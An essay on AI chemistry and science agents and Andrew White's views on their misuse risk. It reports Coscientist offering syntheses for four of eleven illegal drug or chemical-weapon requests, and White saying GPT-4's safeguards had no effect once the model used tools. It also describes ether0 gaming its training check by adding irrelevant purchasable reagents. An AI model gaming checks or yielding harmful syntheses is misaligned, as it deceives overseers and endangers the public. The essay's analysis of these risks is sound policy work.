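Daniil Boiko, Robert MacKnight and Gabe Gomes at Carnegie Mellon University were working on a similar agent at the same time. They described it in *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models*, also in April 2023, and later named it Coscientist. Like ChemCrow, it used GPT-4 to plan chemistry and operate laboratory equipment, though Bran and colleagues note that it concentrated on cloud labs.

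Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes tested their agent for misuse by asking it to make 11 illegal drugs or chemical weapons. It offered a synthesis for four and refused the other seven. Eleven requests are too few for a precise failure rate, and the syntheses it offered may not work. Still, this is better evidence than ChemCrow's two cases, both refusals, because it includes failures and a total to compare them with.

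They then called on OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic to make the strongest possible effort to keep their models safe, and on physical scientists to help these companies develop guardrails. This division of labour makes sense because the companies control what their models refuse but may need chemists to tell them which chemistry is dangerous.

They also held back more than ChemCrow's builders, who put part of their code online under an open licence. When the work appeared in *Nature* in December 2023, the group said it would release the full code, data and prompts only after the United States developed regulations for AI in science. In the meantime, it published a simplified version of the code and let the journal's reviewers use the working system.

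### Openness and the hazard of demonstrations

In the journal article, Bran and colleagues defend "open and transparent science", arguing that it allows broad oversight and feedback. Their own record supports this, because outsiders can see from their published notebooks that the safety checks did not always appear before a synthesis. Apart from the reviewers, nobody outside Carnegie Mellon could have examined the full Coscientist in that way.

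Developers can be open about a system without publishing every misuse test in full. Readers need to know that a test took place, how many requests the testers made and how many got past the safeguards. They rarely need the transcript, which is the part most likely to help someone repeat the misuse. Deleting it from a later version does not take it back from people who read the earlier one. OpenAI partly took this approach with GPT-4. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) calls the company's account of its testing "unusually explicit", although OpenAI published few of the weapons-related examples.

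The ChemCrow team was right to remove the demonstration, since a general description would have made the same point, but it should have kept the warning. Without it, readers of the journal article were unaware that the authors had once considered GPT-4's safeguards fragile in this kind of system.

*A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, a later paper that White co-wrote, still warns that ChemCrow could be used maliciously and gives this as the reason for its safety checks. The review also quotes accuracy scores from the early preprint, so its account of the risk probably comes from there too.

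A short table of harmful requests and refusals, with no compounds named, would have kept the warning in the article and supported it better than v1 did. The referees could have checked the transcripts in confidence.

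## Andrew White's later views on autonomous science

Soon after ChemCrow, White turned from chemistry to automating science more broadly. In 2023 he and Sam Rodriques founded FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco funded mainly by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. In 2025 White gave up his tenured post at Rochester and co-founded Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse. In the slides for his April 2026 talk, *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale*, he lists the company as having 50 employees and $70 million in seed funding. White therefore has a large stake in automated science, which is a reason to check his reassurances about misuse. He doesn't always promote the field, however, and has been notably sceptical about laboratory robots.

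White discussed misuse at some length in a January 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Automating Science*, and described how Washington reacted to ChemCrow.

### The Washington briefings

White says the preprint "set off this crazy storm" among people already anxious about AI. By his account, the national security adviser presented it to the president around the time of a summit with the heads of technology companies, and White visited the White House. He also met several "three letter agencies". One asked how the work changed the situation with explosives, and another asked about nuclear "breakout time", the time a country would need to make enough material for a weapon. White told them he wasn't really sure. He thinks they came to him because there were so few experts on AI and science.

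This story seems to rest on White's memory alone. Latent Space's show notes name the adviser as Jake Sullivan and put the presentation in a 30-minute block, but they accompany the interview, so they are not independent evidence. They also date ChemCrow to March 2023, a month too early. White can be imprecise about details too. In *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, a late 2024 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled that ChemCrow's new chromophore had missed its target by about 15 nanometres, but the published figure is 33.

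Still, a separate demonstration from the time makes White's account more plausible, though it doesn't confirm it. Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024) describes a man who carried a box of ingredients for a bioweapon into a secure building next to the White House in April 2023. He told officials that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe, and they were alarmed.

### What White thinks holds attackers back

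In the 2026 interview, White came closer to answering the agencies. He described nuclear weapons work as mostly moving and processing a lot of material. He said a language model might help someone organise that work, but he doesn't think it speeds the work up meaningfully.

White said the big question about chemical and biological weapons a few years ago was how far attackers were "intellectually bottlenecked", or held back by a lack of knowledge. He thinks the first answer, in 2023, was that they basically weren't, because most of the relevant facts were already public. Concern then moved to tacit knowledge, the practical skills people learn at the bench and rarely write down. White sees "some risk" there, and he credits other groups with testing for it and AI companies with filtering such requests. He says he hasn't seen much evidence that AI has sped up this kind of work in practice.

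He is less relaxed about what comes next. He describes an emerging second wave of risks, in which models troubleshoot experiments as they happen or help with the computational side of the work. Some of these scenarios were "too far fetched to consider two years ago" but now seem realistic to him, and he doesn't think anyone has solved them. He also thinks people in AI safety overlook how much AI helps with ordinary logistics, such as finding suppliers and estimating prices. (He compares this to email, which also made it easier to order equipment.)

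White said that the first wave of feared uses did not "come to pass", but he did not say whether the alarm of 2023 was justified. When the hosts asked whether the subject needed more attention, he said he gets "waves of angst" about AI and at other times thinks he needs to mellow out. He concluded that his opinion was "not formed fully".

White argues that attackers have gained little both because the facts were already public and because companies filter their models. The absence of visible harm is consistent with either explanation, so it doesn't show that a model without filters would be safe. If public access to the facts is the reason, such a model would be about as safe as a filtered one, but if filtering is the reason, it could be much more dangerous. The difference matters most for open models, which people can run on their own computers.

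His view has also changed over the years. In the 2024 interview he recalled that GPT-4's answers about dangerous chemistry had "spooked" him at first. When he drew the structures and followed the atoms from one step to the next, he realised that the model had made the chemistry up. For the next couple of months he dismissed the concern. Connecting the model to tools in late 2022 changed his mind again. Once it could call tools, he said, OpenAI's attempted mitigations "had no influence whatsoever".

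White's statement is stronger than the first preprint's warning about fragile safeguards, and he made it months after the journal article had dropped that warning. He, at least, had evidently not changed his mind about what he saw in 2022.

He also helped test o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. He said it came close to completing some "pretty wild ideas" but got stuck on key steps. He said chemistry was "still not there" while biology was getting very close, and he expected the next release to manage the planning. In 2024 he still attributed the limit partly to weaknesses in the models, but by 2026 he put more emphasis on physical work and on facts already being public.

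### The biosecurity case against him

Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is much more worried. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argues that a biological weapon could be worse than anything in nature. Engineers already make materials stronger than any natural ones, he says, and AI could likewise help even a state such as Russia build a worse weapon than the world has yet seen. According to the 80,000 Hours summary, he thinks AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability.

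White and Moulange were not responding to each other, and they differ partly because they have different weapons in mind. White's best argument, about handling material, is most convincing for nuclear weapons. It is weaker for biology, where he thought in 2024 that models were close to competent at planning routine laboratory work. White himself says that the categories differ.

White and Moulange also differ over what knowledge is scarce. White's point about public information may hold for existing weapons, but it does little to answer Moulange's concern about new and worse agents, which public sources can't describe because nobody has invented them. White is closer to Moulange here than his remarks about 2023 suggest, because his "second wave" accepts that a lack of knowledge may limit some of the computational scenarios.

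White and Moulange also disagree on the facts about who could attempt an attack. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Moulange expects the range of possible attackers to expand dramatically as AI agents complete more steps of a biological workflow without human help. White has seen little acceleration so far. Both could be right, because White is describing the recent past and Moulange is predicting the effects of more autonomous agents.

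White and Moulange differ on how much risk to accept. White gives weight to the lack of evidence that AI has helped attackers in practice. Moulange argues that waiting for such evidence would be a poor policy, because the harm could be catastrophic and defences take time to build. He puts access controls, which restrict who can use a tool, first among three kinds of defence, but ranks them as the least robust. Moulange has the better case for the most capable biological models. It is less clear that his argument justifies restricting a narrow chemistry model like the one White's group released in 2025.

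### The release of ether0

That model, ether0, reasons in English and answers with a molecule. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues made it by further training an open 24-billion-parameter language model on chemistry problems, as they describe in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025). White was one of the two supervisors. His slides list 577,790 training problems of 17 kinds, such as predicting the product of a reaction or making a molecule more soluble.

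FutureHouse released ether0 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. In its announcement, *ether0*, FutureHouse writes that it takes dual-use risk "seriously" and already monitors and filters the agents on its own platform. Since it can't do that with an open model, it gave ether0 additional training to prevent misuse. It "primarily considered internationally controlled compounds", a similar starting point to ChemCrow's control-list check.

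On ether0's model page, FutureHouse (2025) acknowledges that the model can alter a molecule's toxicity. It doesn't consider this a safety risk, because the structures of toxic and narcotic compounds "are generally known". It adds that the model is no more helpful than a web search or a language model of similar size for tacit knowledge, such as how to purify a product or make it in larger amounts. An account called "whitead", presumably White's, added safety notes to the page, and the reasoning resembles what he said in the interview seven months later.

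The point about tacit knowledge is the stronger of the two, because a model that answers with a structure leaves most of the practical work undone. Neither the point about known structures nor White's argument about public facts covers new molecules, which were a concern behind his 2023 paper on censoring data. Only about 1% of ether0's training problems dealt with safety or lethal doses, and those came from a public database.

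The training also showed how easily a chemistry model can satisfy a test without doing useful chemistry. White's team wanted ether0 to propose reactions from purchasable ingredients, but at first required only one ingredient to be purchasable. The model began adding nitrogen, which is easy to buy but took no part in the reaction. When the team required the purchasable ingredient to take part, the model switched to trivial acid-base reactions that moved a single atom. White eventually built a catalogue of purchasable compounds so that the program could check every ingredient.

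### What White thinks limits science

White thinks physical work holds back science too. In 2026, he said that even a far better model could propose only a slightly cleverer first experiment, and that somebody would then have to measure something. In a September 2025 post, he considered avoiding measurement by simulating a human cell atom by atom. He estimated that simulating one day of the cell's life would take 10³⁸ arithmetic operations. He expected this to become possible in 2074, using 200 terawatts of power, roughly ten times humanity's current rate of energy use.

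Simpler calculations don't always save much money either. In 2024 White estimated that accurately calculating whether a small molecule binds to a protein cost $10 to $15, while the experiment cost about $20. Both costs had been falling at a similar rate. Clinical research is slower still. He said it takes about seven years to get from a proposed mechanism to the trials that show whether a drug works, and by then many of the people who began the project have left.

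White thinks the immediate bottleneck for an AI system working with a lab is "something silly", such as knowing which chemicals are in stock and how long the others will take to arrive. He also thinks logistics is where AI gives ordinary help to people with bad intentions, so a tool that solves the problem for a research lab could solve it for them as well. Suppliers would then have more reason to check who their customers are.

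The other limit he emphasises is "taste", or judging which results would be interesting and important. FutureHouse tried to teach its agents this by having people choose between hypotheses the agents had written. The raters paid attention to tone, the number of specific facts and whether the experiment was feasible, but much less to what would change if the hypothesis turned out to be true.

White has become more open to letting software arrange experiments, though his expectations of AI reasoning have changed more than his expectations of lab robots. In 2024 he doubted that a system would order mouse experiments from a contract research organisation, a company that runs experiments for clients, and said such work would have to go "hand in hand with humans". In 2026 he said that models might not need an automated lab, because they could email such a company, or tell a person what to do and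 then watch a video of the result.

### What Robin and Kosmos leave to people

Robin, a system that FutureHouse introduced in 2025, follows this division of labour. It generates many hypotheses, uses the literature and existing data to discard weak ones, and proposes experiments. People run the experiments, then Robin analyses the results and suggests next steps. FutureHouse (2025) says that Robin automated the "key intellectual steps" of the scientific process, which excludes the bench work.

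White's main example is a search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people. Robin suggested ripasudil, an existing drug. The team asked eye specialists to rank the hypotheses. The specialists roughly agreed on the top ten, but their rankings were otherwise mostly noise, and their favourite was not the one that succeeded in the lab. White took this as a reason to trust experiments over expert opinion. It is only one case, and four weeks of laboratory tests can't show that a drug helps patients. White conceded that a 2012 master's thesis may have proposed the same mechanism.

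Kosmos, which followed later in 2025, works for longer without supervision. It alternates between reading papers and analysing data, and keeps what it learns in a shared store that White calls a world model. His April 2026 slides describe a test in which outside research groups supplied data from lab experiments they had already done. Kosmos reproduced three findings that the groups had not yet published and made four new ones.

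Human reviewers agreed with Kosmos's interpretations of its results only a little over half the time. White defends this figure, arguing that scientific questions usually have more than two possible answers, but he also says the system most needs to improve at interpretation. He attributes the problem to taste, because Kosmos may rate a result as exciting when people find it dull.

In his slides, White gives Kosmos as the example of an "AI Scientist", a system that is autonomous and can execute experiments. FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* uses a stricter standard, proposed by White, in which the user gives only a general direction and the system returns experimental results and a paper that could pass peer review. FutureHouse writes that no system has fully met this standard, "including ours". On the same page, it claims that Kosmos can compress six months of research into a day,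 which can only be true of research that doesn't have to wait for an experiment.

White expects scientists to become "agent wranglers" who explore a hundred ideas at once. He doesn't expect demand for scientists to fall, because he sees no limit to the number of discoveries left to make. But he admits that a research director with a million dollars to spend might choose computing over ten new employees.

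### Hands-on work in 2026

People did most of the experiments at FutureHouse in March 2025, according to Rodriques in Duoto's *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*. He called laboratory robotics a sensing problem, because a biologist can tilt a tube towards the light and see what is in it, which is hard for a robot with a camera. But he was interested in humanoid robots for one-off experiments. White had been "pretty bearish" on laboratory robotics a few months earlier, and said FutureHouse would happily buy the technology if someone else made it work.

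White said in 2024 that IBM's robot had not finished making the new chromophore from the ChemCrow project, and that a person did the last step because the team was short of time. The published procedure describes only ordinary bench work. In the same interview he agreed that people still do some of the work inside commercial cloud labs, after joking that this was "supposed to be a secret". He thought such labs might automate about 98% of a process and leave the rest to people, because a person can do an awkward task in two minutes and automating it would gain little.

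Some labs have since become impressive. At Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston, one-armed robots in glass cases work on separate projects, and a large screen shows a colour-coded schedule (Michigan Public, 2026). The founders want human scientists to oversee the robots. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where machines mix powders past midnight with nobody present.

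These labs do best with repetitive work. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* explains that laboratory automation grew out of the assembly line and tends to fail when a cap sticks or a tube is out of place. Startups such as Medra are trying to build robots that can adapt. Carroll (2026), in *For automation the wet lab has an incredibly long tail*, expects automation to advance one protocol at a time, starting with those most worth automating, while people move to whatever remains. If so, a lab that runs all night without staff can still depend on people for most kinds of experiment.

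White's argument about attackers assumes that they have to do the physical work themselves, but a customer of a remote lab hands much of that work to the lab. White didn't mention remote labs when he discussed weapons in 2026, although ChemCrow had used one and his April slides still list a "self-driving robotic lab" among the tools of its successor. His slides for another April talk, *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026*, describe agents that work independently, like colleagues. The only safety measures in those slides concern software, such as running an agent's code in an isolated environment and protecting passwords.

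As autonomous labs need fewer technicians who might notice a suspicious order, catching such orders will depend more on the operator's rules about whom it serves and what it will make.
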